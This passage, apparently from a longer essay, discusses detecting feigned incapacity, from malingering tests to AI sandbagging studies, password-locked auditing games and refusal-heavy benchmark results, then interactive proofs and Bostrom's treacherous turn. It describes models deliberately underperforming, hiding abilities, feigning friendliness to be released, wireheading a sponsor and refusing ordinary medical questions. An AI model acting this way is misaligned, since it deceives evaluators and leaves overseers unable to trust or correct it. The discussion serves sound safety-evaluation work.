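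In a test by Frederick and Foster, the questions ranged from very easy to almost impossible. Genuine test-takers did well at first and then gradually worse. Feigners scored below chance on the easy questions and close to chance on the hard ones. They could deliberately miss an easy question, but on the hardest ones they didn't know which answer to avoid.

### Tests that need no honest answers

A doctor who suspects that a patient is feigning blindness can look for reactions that are hard to control and don't require the patient to say anything. If a striped drum turns in front of someone who can see it, their eyes follow a stripe, jerk back and follow another. The doctor can also slowly tilt a large mirror in front of the patient's face, because a seeing person's eyes tend to follow the reflection.

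These reactions are strong evidence of sight, though they don't rule out partial loss of it. Their absence is much weaker evidence of blindness, because some people can suppress the response to the drum by looking past it. A pupil that narrows in light is weaker evidence of sight than these reactions, since damage to the visual part of the brain can blind someone and leave that reflex intact.

Other tests exploit what feigners believe about blindness. A doctor may ask the patient to touch the tips of their two index fingers together. A blind person can do this easily because it doesn't require sight, but a feigner may miss on purpose. For deafness in one ear, an examiner can play the same tone in both ears at once, making it louder in the supposedly deaf one. A person with two good ears hears only the louder tone, so a feigner hears it only in the "deaf" ear and will deny hearing anything.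 A person who was really deaf in that ear would report the quieter tone in the other.

### AI systems that do badly on purpose

An AI system is *sandbagging* when it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and add safeguards if they find any. A model that hid such an ability could reach the public without those safeguards. A dishonest developer might also train a model to do badly on other people's tests.

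Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models, when told to, could do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while answering other questions normally. This showed that the models could sandbag, but not that they would do so unprompted. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) also mentions two other results from 2024. Tice and colleagues found that adding random noise to a model could reveal abilities it was hiding. Meinke and colleagues found that some models underperformed without being told to, in an artificial situation where a high score would have had consequences they acted to avoid.

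Examiners can interpret a score of 40 on a memory test because they know how well real patients do. For a new AI model, there may be nothing to compare a score with. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means performing below the model's own capability, which may be unknown.

*Below-Chance Blindness* describes an attempt to avoid this difficulty by using the forced-choice method on small language models. A score below chance would show that a model knew the answers, whatever its level of ability. But when told to underperform, the models did not systematically avoid the right answers. The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), found that Llama-3-8B instead tended to favour certain positions in the list of answers. This is a useful sign of deliberate underperformance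 in that model, but according to the paper, a more sophisticated model could in principle imitate an honest pattern of answers as well as an honest score.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging can produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to five ordinary models. Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six and Llama-3.3-70B on three, while the other three models never did. A confession from either Llama model is therefore weak evidence that it is sandbagging.

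Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it can be much more informative. In the experiments of *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models that underperformed nearly always revealed in their reasoning that they had decided to. The researchers searched the text for telltale words and had another model look for indirect phrasing. This method works only if the model writes out its thoughts about underperforming, and a model trained to underperform may not need to.

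### The UK institute's auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic gave detection methods a harder test, a contest between a red team and a blue team of three or four people each. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests. It also gave some of the models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

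The researchers knew which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, because a secret password restored those models' full performance. A model counted as a sandbagger only if it scored at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The password gave no help with the questions, so the improvement showed that the model already had the ability.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and suspected all three honest models. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two models correctly. The first result shows that the team's methods gave it little help, but not that the team was worse than a guesser, because someone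 tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the answers and rewording the questions | Mostly worked in an easier practice game, but not in the final one |
| Looking for signs of deception inside the model | Correctly indicated sandbagging in one model, but harmless habits set off false alarms |
| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some honest models |
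| Training on other tests, or against refusing | Neither removed the sandbagging nor revealed it |

Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer was enough to restore its performance. One example can't teach a model a difficult subject, so a large improvement suggests that it already knew the material. In Block's terms, the training changes the model's disposition but has little effect on its capacity. But honest models sometimes improved too, perhaps because the example showed them what kind of answer the test required. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at proving that it happened. Removing it may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model is.

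The researchers cautiously recommend such training for now. Models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform to pursue their own goals, because the latter might resist the training. The study included ten models, counting those in the practice game, but only one blue team, and both final sandbaggers came from the same base model. The tests also had clear right answers, and hidden underperformance may be harder to spot in open-ended work.

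Developers also check their own models for sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with and without certain safeguards, reports a search of 2,440 records of tests for dangerous abilities. An earlier Claude model scored each record for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and a researcher read the nine that scored high enough to need review. In six of these, a version trained not to refuse had considered refusing and then done the work. In two, that version wrote that it would not try very hard at part of a dangerous biology task, though its answers did not seem clearly worse than usual. In the ninth, the model had decided not to cheat on a benchmark.

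Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final version of Mythos 5. It called the check "lightweight", and none of the tests were critical to its decisions about safeguards. The result is some evidence against sandbagging that leaves traces in a model's writing, but much weaker evidence against sandbagging that doesn't.

### When the developer holds the ability back

A model may also fail because its developer has blocked it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said in the system card that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help build frontier language models, such as those about training infrastructure or chip design (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Unlike the restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, this one was invisible to users, so someone could receive a deliberately weakened answer and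 conclude that the model was not very good at the subject.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours, including some who usually agreed with the company about safety. The company apologized and made the restriction visible. According to the revised system card, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answers such requests in Anthropic's own apps, and users are told when this happens. Developers who use the model through their own software get a refusal with a stated reason by default.

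In the original arrangement, Anthropic was hiding the ability, and the model need not have been pretending. An outside evaluator would have had trouble telling a hidden block from sandbagging or inability, because all three can produce the same poor answer. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 might have revealed the block, but only a few trusted partners had access to Mythos 5.

Evaluators must also decide how to score a question that a model was visibly blocked from answering. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Vals AI, a testing company, reported a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, which put Fable 5 in second place. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5’s ability, because the higher one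 includes another model’s answers and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong even if Fable 5 could have answered them.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) counted refusals separately from errors. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, Fable 5 refused 222 and got 36 wrong. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as errors, and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Difficulty explains few of these failures, because three other models, including Opus 4.8, all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

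The 96.6% still doesn't measure what Fable 5 could do on the whole exam, because the refused questions were different from the rest. Of the refused questions, 92.3% came from the exam's basic science section, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. We can conclude only that its unrestricted score would lie between 79.7%, if it knew none of the refused answers, and 97.2%, if it knew them all.

On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases. Okonkwo and colleagues tried several explanations and found that the type of disease predicted refusals best, but not perfectly. Fable 5 answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases from the same source and refused the other. When the researchers reworded the question, it answered 104 of the cases it had refused, and its first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of them, so it could diagnose at least some of the cases it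 had refused. The other models scored between 20.9% and 27.7% on the full test, but this doesn't show that Fable 5 was the better diagnostician, because the 104 cases may have been unusually easy.

If a filter blocks a question because of its subject, before the model sees it, the refusal is equally likely whether or not the model knows the answer, so it is no evidence either way (an evidence ratio of 1). Most of Fable 5's refusals were probably of this kind, because they contained no text. But on another medical test, 39 of its 305 refusals contained substantial clinical reasoning, which could give an evaluator some evidence of what the model knows.

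### What success and failure can prove

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on an AI system's abilities but not an upper one. Solving a hard problem shows that a system can solve at least that problem, once the evaluator has ruled out luck and copied answers and made sure that the system under test did the work. When Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place, the answer demonstrated Opus 4.8's ability.

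A system can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because it is hiding it. The evaluator can make failure more informative by using methods that later users won't have, such as training the model on correct answers or testing a version without safeguards. In an invented example, these methods bring out a hidden ability 90 times in 100, so a system hiding the ability fails 10 times in 100, while a system without it always fails. Failure is then 10 times as likely if the ability is missing (an evidence ratio of 10), and should raise the chance that it is missing from 50% to about 91%.

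However, the 10 in 100 is an estimate of how often a system could keep an ability hidden from these methods. The evaluator can test the methods on systems known to be hiding something, as Taylor and colleagues did, but a new system might be better at hiding than those were. Testing how well the new system can hide wouldn't rule this out, because it could do badly on that test on purpose too.

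## Can an observer recognise an intelligence greater than their own?

Unlike an examiner giving a memory test, someone judging a mind far better than their own often doesn't know which answers are right, so they may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a mistaken one.

In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1927), Socrates raises this problem about doctors. He and Critias are discussing whether temperance could be knowledge of what one knows and doesn't know. People who had such knowledge, and could recognise it in others, would leave every task to somebody who understood it. Socrates asks how they would tell a real doctor from a pretender. They would have to judge whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right. But only somebody who knows medicine can judge that, so people can recognise only experts in their own craft.

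The argument has two premises:

1. To recognise an expert, one has to judge whether what they say and do in their field is right.
2. Only another expert can judge that.

If both are true, only a superintelligence could recognise a superintelligence. But a patient who knows no medicine can often see that a treatment has worked. One recovery proves little, because most fevers pass anyway. But if one doctor's patients recover from similar illnesses far more often than another's, people who know no medicine can see which doctor is better. Socrates considers what the doctor says and does, but not whether the patients recover.

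### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two apparent experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence. All five can help a patient choose between doctors, but some are much less useful when no human is an expert.

| Evidence | Use in judging a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Shows skill in arguing, perhaps for either side |
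| Agreement from other experts | Other AI systems may share the same mistakes |
| Credentials and other experts' assessments | No human is qualified to give them above the human level |
| Interests and biases | Can be a reason for doubt, but the system's aims may be unknown |
| Track record | Still works wherever people can see the results |

A layperson usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true. Goldman suggests that they can notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other answers none, which is some evidence of who knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will look better than a genuine expert who isn't skilled at debate. A superintelligence could presumably win a debate with a human whichever side it took, so its victory would be good evidence that it argues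 well but almost no evidence that its conclusion is true.

Agreement is worth something only if the experts could have disagreed. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To show why counting the followers is useless, he calculates the evidence ratio of two experts, X and Y, both endorsing a claim. Here the ratio compares how probable that is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

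P(X and Y endorse it, if true) / P(X and Y endorse it, if false) = [P(X endorses it, if true) / P(X endorses it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)].

Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI system endorses 90 in 100 true claims and 10 in 100 false ones, so its endorsement has an evidence ratio of 9. If a second system that is equally reliable and makes its mistakes independently endorses the same claim, the combined ratio is 81. If the second system is a copy that always gives the same answer, its agreement has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, and the same is true of any further copies. A system that only sometimes agrees with the first also adds no evidence by agreeing if it is as likely to agree when the claim is false as when it is true. Different models that have learned from much of the same text probably fall between independent systems and copies.

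A conflict of interest can be a good reason for doubt. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. People may know what a developer would gain if customers thought its AI system was brilliant, but know much less about the system's own aims.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He gives the example of a predicted solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether the prediction was true, but anyone there on the day will see for themselves. Somebody whose predictions of this kind keep coming true must have some way of knowing that other people lack, and an observer can conclude this without learning what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers,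 as when a doctor picks the right medicine from thousands.

Levy objects that laypeople often need expertise to judge a track record too. If your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can fit brake pads, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. He adds that people have usually already used track records where they are clear, so the remaining disputes are ones where the record is unclear. This is a strong objection to using Goldman's list to settle public controversies. It is weaker when the aim is to find out how able somebody is, because the observer can then choose questions whose answers will be obvious later.

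### Checking can be easier than finding

An observer doesn't always have to wait until 2130. Suppose someone wants to write 8051 as a product of two smaller numbers. They could divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, when dividing by 83 gives 97. Anyone who is given these two numbers can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

The gap between checking factors and finding them grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but recovering them from their product is so much harder that much of the world's encryption has relied on that difficulty. Nobody has proved that finding answers is harder in general than checking them, which is the P versus NP problem. But it seems to be harder in many cases, and in those cases a weak observer can confirm answers they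 could never have found.

The check does not show how the solver found the answer. A quicker way to factor 8051 is to notice that it is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who noticed this and someone who worked through twenty-three divisions would both write down 83 and 97.

Some true claims don't come with proof that is easy to check. A school's timetabler can prove that a timetable meeting all forty of the teachers' demands exists by producing it. But if she says no such timetable exists, it's unclear what she could produce, short of a list of every possible timetable and what is wrong with each.

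### Questions that a bluffer can't keep answering

An observer can sometimes confirm such a claim by asking questions. For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, then puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them.

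She will always be right if the balls differ in colour, but only half the time if they are the same, because she has to guess. A bluffer has a 1/2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of getting through 20 rounds. Her success therefore has an evidence ratio of about a million, even though the man still can't see the difference.

Arora and Barak (2007) give a similar example in *Computational Complexity*, in which Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur pours them into two unmarked cups in random order while her back is turned, and she says which is which. They repeat this fifty times. Someone who was only guessing would get all fifty right about once in 10^15 attempts.

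Palamedes had to be clever enough to think of something Odysseus hadn't prepared for, but the colour-blind man needs only a fair coin that his friend can't see. If the balls are the same colour, no amount of intelligence will improve her guesses, so the test works just as well on a superintelligence.

But he has to be sure that nothing else reveals the swap. A scratch on one ball or a change in his expression, like the ones Clever Hans noticed, would be enough. Strictly, the test shows that the friend can tell the balls apart, not that she does so by colour.

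Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof, an idea Shieber borrowed for his version of the Turing test. The party making the claim is the prover and the party checking it is the verifier. If the claim is true, some prover must be able to convince the verifier with high probability. If it is false, no prover may have more than a low probability of convincing the verifier, whatever its strategy or computing power. In the standard definition, these probabilities are at least 2/3 and at most 1/3, and the verifier can bring them as close to 1 and 0 as desired by repeating the procedure.

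### What IP = PSPACE adds

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such tests work for a vast range of claims. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, is that two sets of yes-or-no questions are identical. IP is the set of questions for which a prover can convince a verifier with limited time that the answer is yes. PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. "Reasonable" means that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

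PSPACE includes many questions about strategy, such as whether the first player in a board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves can guarantee a win however the opponent plays. A superhuman player could in principle convince a much weaker one that the answer is yes, without going through every line of play.

The method turns the claim into a sum and then tests the sum at a random point. For example, adding up *x* + *xy* over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Suppose a bluffer says the total is 4.

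1. The verifier asks for a formula for the total when *y* has been both 0 and 1 but *x* is left open. The correct one is 3*x*. Its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 3, which would expose the bluff.
2. The bluffer therefore sends a different formula, such as 2*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
3. The verifier picks a random *x* from 0 to 100, say 10. The bluffer's formula gives 21. The verifier works out the original formula at *x* = 10, which is 10 when *y* = 0 and 20 when *y* = 1. These add up to 30, so the bluffer has lied.

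The formulas 3*x* and 2*x* + 1 agree only at *x* = 1, so this bluff had one chance in 101 of surviving. When there are more variables, the verifier deals with them one at a time, and each random choice forces the bluffer to defend a new false claim. If there are *n* variables, the formula has degree *d* (its highest total power) and the verifier chooses among *p* numbers, where *p* is a prime, then Arora and Barak show that the verifier catches a false claim with a probability of at least

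(1 − *d*/*p*)^*n*.

A prover might claim to know how many combinations of 100 yes-or-no choices satisfy 100 conditions, each involving three of the choices. A computer trying a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to try all 2^100. The formula's degree is at most 300 and the method uses a prime larger than 2^100, so a false count would pass the verifier's hundred rounds less than once in 10^25 attempts.

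The theorem assumes that the verifier carries out the procedure correctly and chooses numbers that the prover can't predict. (The prover may see each choice once the verifier has made it. The example with the two balls depends on secrecy, but there is always another procedure that doesn't.) It also assumes that somebody has stated the question exactly, so it doesn't cover questions like "Is this economic policy wise?", which don't belong to PSPACE or any other complexity class.

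The prover may also need enormous computing power to give the right answers. A superintelligence would still be a physical machine, so it might know that a claim is true but be unable to complete the proof. Its failure to convince the verifier would therefore be only weak evidence against the claim, even though its success would be excellent evidence for it.

An observer who can question two provers separately can check even more. Arora and Barak compare this with police interrogating two suspects in different rooms, who may have agreed on a story but can't consult each other about an unexpected question. The guarantee no longer holds if the provers find a way to communicate.

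### Computer-checked proofs by AI systems

A written mathematical proof, like the factors of 8051, is usually far easier to check than to find. If someone writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check the proof. The program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how clever they were.

Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, each with a version in Lean,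 according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The proofs settled a problem open since the late 1970s by showing that computing the "permanent", a quantity calculated from a table of ordinary numbers, takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the table's size.

The checks establish that the theorems follow from the usual axioms. People still have to read the formal statements to confirm that they mean what mathematicians intended, because the computer can't check that. But the statements are usually far shorter than the proofs, and people can read them without following the arguments.

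The two results are evidence of different abilities. The agents in the Fermat project could learn from Wiles's proof, so their result shows that they could turn a very long human argument into one with no gaps. There was no proof of VP ≠ VNP to copy, and human experts had been trying to find one for more than forty years. An AI system without great mathematical ability would almost certainly not have produced one. In Goldman's terms, the proof is a very strong addition to a track record, and observers could confirm it without having to wait, as they would for a predicted eclipse.

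Observers can infer much less about how broad the ability is. If AI is a strange intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, a system could surpass every mathematician at this kind of problem and still give poor marriage advice. The Fermat proof also doesn't show what one agent could do alone, because dozens of agents and a person produced it.

A proof that passes the check also doesn't show how well its author understood it. Lean would accept the same file from a system that saw why the theorem had to be true and from one that tried vast numbers of steps until some fitted together. The follow-up questions that reveal a human author's understanding would help here too, and a computer could check many of the answers.

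### Skill that looks like error

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game baffled professional commentators, and some thought it was a mistake. DeepMind said the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as one of the finest of the match.

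A move that looks wrong to an expert may come from a much better player or a much worse one. The worse player is probably more likely, since weak players make so many mistakes. So the experts' reaction was reasonable, and the move alone could not have shown them how good AlphaGo was. The match results could, because a player weaker than Lee would hardly ever have beaten him by four games to one.

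Lee's only win shows that trusting every strange move would also be a mistake. In the fourth game he played an unexpected move 78, and AlphaGo's reply at move 79 really was bad. Someone who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's oddest moves were its best would have misjudged move 79.

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to illustrate how expert grading can fail once machines surpass the experts. In 1970 the best chess programs were much weaker than grandmasters, so researchers could have measured progress by asking grandmasters to grade each move. That method would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. Researchers avoided the problem by having the programs play one another, which shows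 which program is stronger even when a grandmaster who loses every game to both can't easily tell.

Most subjects have no such contest. When people and machines both get full marks on the hardest exam available, the exam can't show which is better or by how much. Manheim points out that even an objective measure can have a ceiling. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but their makers limit them to the legal speed, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at twice that speed.

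### A contest of imitation

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes a contest between any two conversational agents, A and B. A judge of type B converses with either another B or an A imitating a B, with equal probability. If the judge identifies its partner correctly no more than about half the time, A counts as at least as intelligent as B. If A can pass for B but B can't pass for A, A counts as strictly more intelligent.

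A weak observer could run this contest, although the judge has to be a superintelligence to test whether a human can pass for one. The observer tosses the coin, so they know which witness is which and can count the judge's correct answers, just as the colour-blind man scores his friend.

It is less clear that the contest measures intelligence. On a definition like this, GPT-4.5 would count as at least as intelligent as the judges it fooled in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Mitropolsky doesn't specify how long the conversation should last, and a longer one with better questions would be more demanding. But even a very simple machine could win the other half of the contest if all its copies knew a secret password, because they could recognise one another and no human could imitate them.

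Mitropolsky also says that any two agents are comparable. That doesn't follow from the definition, because people and Block's Martians might each easily spot the other's impostors, and then neither would count as at least as intelligent as the other. His proof that the ranking is consistent (if A is at least as intelligent as B, and B as C, then A is at least as intelligent as C) covers only a restricted class of agents and a modified version of the contest.

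### Medicine, strategy and ethics

A medical AI system can get a lower score because it is more accurate than the doctors it is marked against. In an invented example, radiologists find 50 of the 60 cancers in a set of scans and an AI system finds all 60, with no false alarms from either. If researchers mark the system against the radiologists' verdicts, it appears to have made ten mistakes, while a system that copied the radiologists would get a perfect score.

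The ten patients' cancers may become visible to everyone a year later, like Goldman's eclipse. Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and look, but researchers can plan to follow every patient when they design a study.

Treatment recommendations are harder to check, because doctors won't follow one they think is wrong, and then nobody finds out what it would have done. A randomized trial could compare the recommended treatment with the one doctors prefer, and show which works better even if nobody understands why. But before doctors could ethically offer the strange treatment, they would need some reason to think it might be as good as theirs. The system's record on less risky recommendations might give them one.

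Strategic decisions often have no comparison group. A government fights a particular war or responds to a particular pandemic only once, so it can't see what would have happened had it acted differently. Levy notes that experts still disagree about whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm. Part of that question is how many deaths a recession causes. By one estimate, the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, but there is also evidence that death rates tend to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree about lockdowns years later, they might never know whether a superintelligence's advice had been right.

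The government could still ask the adviser for predictions along the way, such as how many people will be in hospital in three weeks if schools stay open. If these keep coming true, they are good evidence that the adviser understands how the disease spreads. They are weaker evidence that the overall plan is wise, because that also depends on how to weigh one person's schooling against another's life.

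Ethical claims are harder still to check, since no later event would settle them the way an eclipse settles a prediction. An observer can check the facts that a moral argument relies on and whether its conclusions contradict one another. These checks can expose a bad argument, but many incompatible moral views would pass them. People sometimes decide later that an unpopular moral view was right, as with early opposition to slavery. But they judge it by the moral views they hold by then, so later agreement is not an independent test.

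If an observer finds a person's moral argument convincing, that is usually some evidence that the argument is sound. It is weaker evidence when the speaker could argue just as convincingly for the opposite. So if a superintelligence reached a moral conclusion that seemed wrong to almost everyone, people might have no way to tell whether it was right, like AlphaGo's move 37, or a mistake, like its move 79.

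### Is there a mathematical limit on recognising intelligence?

Some researchers think the problem is more fundamental than a lack of good tests. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, a 1950s result about properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues give "display superintelligence" as an example.

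The theorem follows from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of superintelligence, and that a superintelligent program S existed. To find out whether a program T ever stops, they could write a new program that first runs T and then, if T stops, behaves exactly like S. The new program would display superintelligence only if T stops, because otherwise it would never reply to anything. The detector's result for the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops, and since no procedure can reveal this for every T, a perfect detector can't exist.

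*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) objects to a 2021 version of the argument on the grounds that intelligence probably doesn't depend only on a program's outputs. Fox imagines a ChatGPT that gives the same replies as the real one but takes a year to produce each. Most people would think it less intelligent, or not intelligent at all. If speed matters, two programs with identical outputs can differ in intelligence, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

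The proof above shows why speed matters. If T runs for a thousand years before it stops, the new program will reply a thousand years late, and a detector that takes speed into account could reject it without working out whether T ever stops. Block's memorizing machine offers another way to reach Fox's conclusion. Block argued that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its replies. If so, intelligence isn't a property of outputs alone.

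Fox does not claim to have shown that a perfect detector is possible. He only conjectures that intelligence requires a limit on time, and some properties that depend on how a program works are also undecidable. He concludes that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence more exactly. That seems right, and it means Alfonseca and colleagues' claim doesn't follow from the theorem without a further assumption about what intelligence is.

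Even if Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. Fox stresses that it doesn't prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. No procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will stop. The theorem would also allow a detector that is right 99 times in 100, or one that is always right about the programs people actually build and fails only on contrived ones, such as those that begin by running T.

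Computer scientists face the same limit with ordinary software, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it works correctly. Arora and Barak describe how Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan worked around this by checking one answer at a time. Suppose a program reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of one network's points would turn it into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the program which original the shuffled network matches, just as the colour-blind man asks about the balls. If the networks are really the same, the program can only guess. If it answers correctly in all of 20 rounds, the networks almost certainly differ, but this doesn't show whether the program will be right next time.

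## Could a superintelligence feign stupidity or sanity?

The colour-blind man depends on his friend's willingness to show that she can tell the two balls apart. If she wanted to hide this ability, she could choose each answer by tossing her own coin, and her score would look like a guesser's. Similarly, people would learn little from testing the ability of a superintelligence that would rather look ordinary.

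The argument that observers couldn't see through such an act has three premises:

1. A superintelligence could predict how its observers would interpret whatever it said or did.
2. It might gain from seeming weaker, or better disposed towards them, than it really was.
3. It could behave as they would expect a weaker or better-disposed system to behave.

If all three are true, observers learn very little from modest or friendly conduct, because they would see it whether it was real or feigned. Suppose a well-disposed system passes 99 in 100 safety tests, and a superintelligent pretender, knowing this, matches that rate. Each pass has an evidence ratio of 1, so observers who thought there was a 10% chance of pretence before the tests should still think so after a thousand.

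The argument shouldn't make observers think pretence is more likely, either, because it gives no reason to suspect any particular system. They have to estimate the chance of pretence from other evidence, such as how the developers trained the system. Tests can still catch a system that has bad aims and doesn't hide them.

### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers a plan in which developers keep an AI system in a closed environment, watch how it behaves, and let it out only if it is friendly and cooperative. He argues that the plan fails because a clever enough unfriendly system will realise that it must act friendly to be let out. It cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own aims without warning once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.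 He adds that such a system might also hide some of its progress and deliberately fail the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone too soon.

In Bostrom's story, experience makes people less careful. Driverless vehicles and military drones have accidents at first, which investigators blame on the software's poor judgement, and each cleverer version has fewer. People conclude that cleverer systems are safer. They have plenty of evidence, but all of it comes from systems too weak to gain anything by pretending.

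In another of his examples, the system doesn't pretend. Its developers give it the final aim of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. When it becomes capable enough, it finds a more reliable method, putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. An examiner looking for a hidden plan at the earlier stage would have found none. People had misunderstood the system's aim from the start, but this didn't show until it had more options.

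### What would a sane superintelligence be like?

By most human standards, a superintelligence would be sane almost by definition. It would know what it was doing and which acts people call wrong. It might hold an odd false belief or two, but it could hardly reason so well if it had lost contact with reality. People might not recognise its aims as worth having, though, so feigning sanity would mostly mean feigning ordinary aims.

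David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason doesn't set anyone's final aims. People can use reason to discover what is true and how to reach a given end, but not to show that the end is worth wanting. He thought a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when someone picks means that won't work. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

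Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" applies a similar idea to machines. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system might care only about making as many paperclips as possible, or about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The paperclip maker could reason flawlessly about metallurgy, finance and what its owners want to hear, all to make more paperclips. A psychiatrist who asked it about dates, logic or current events would find nothing wrong, though its purpose would look mad. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't imply that developers are likely to build this one.

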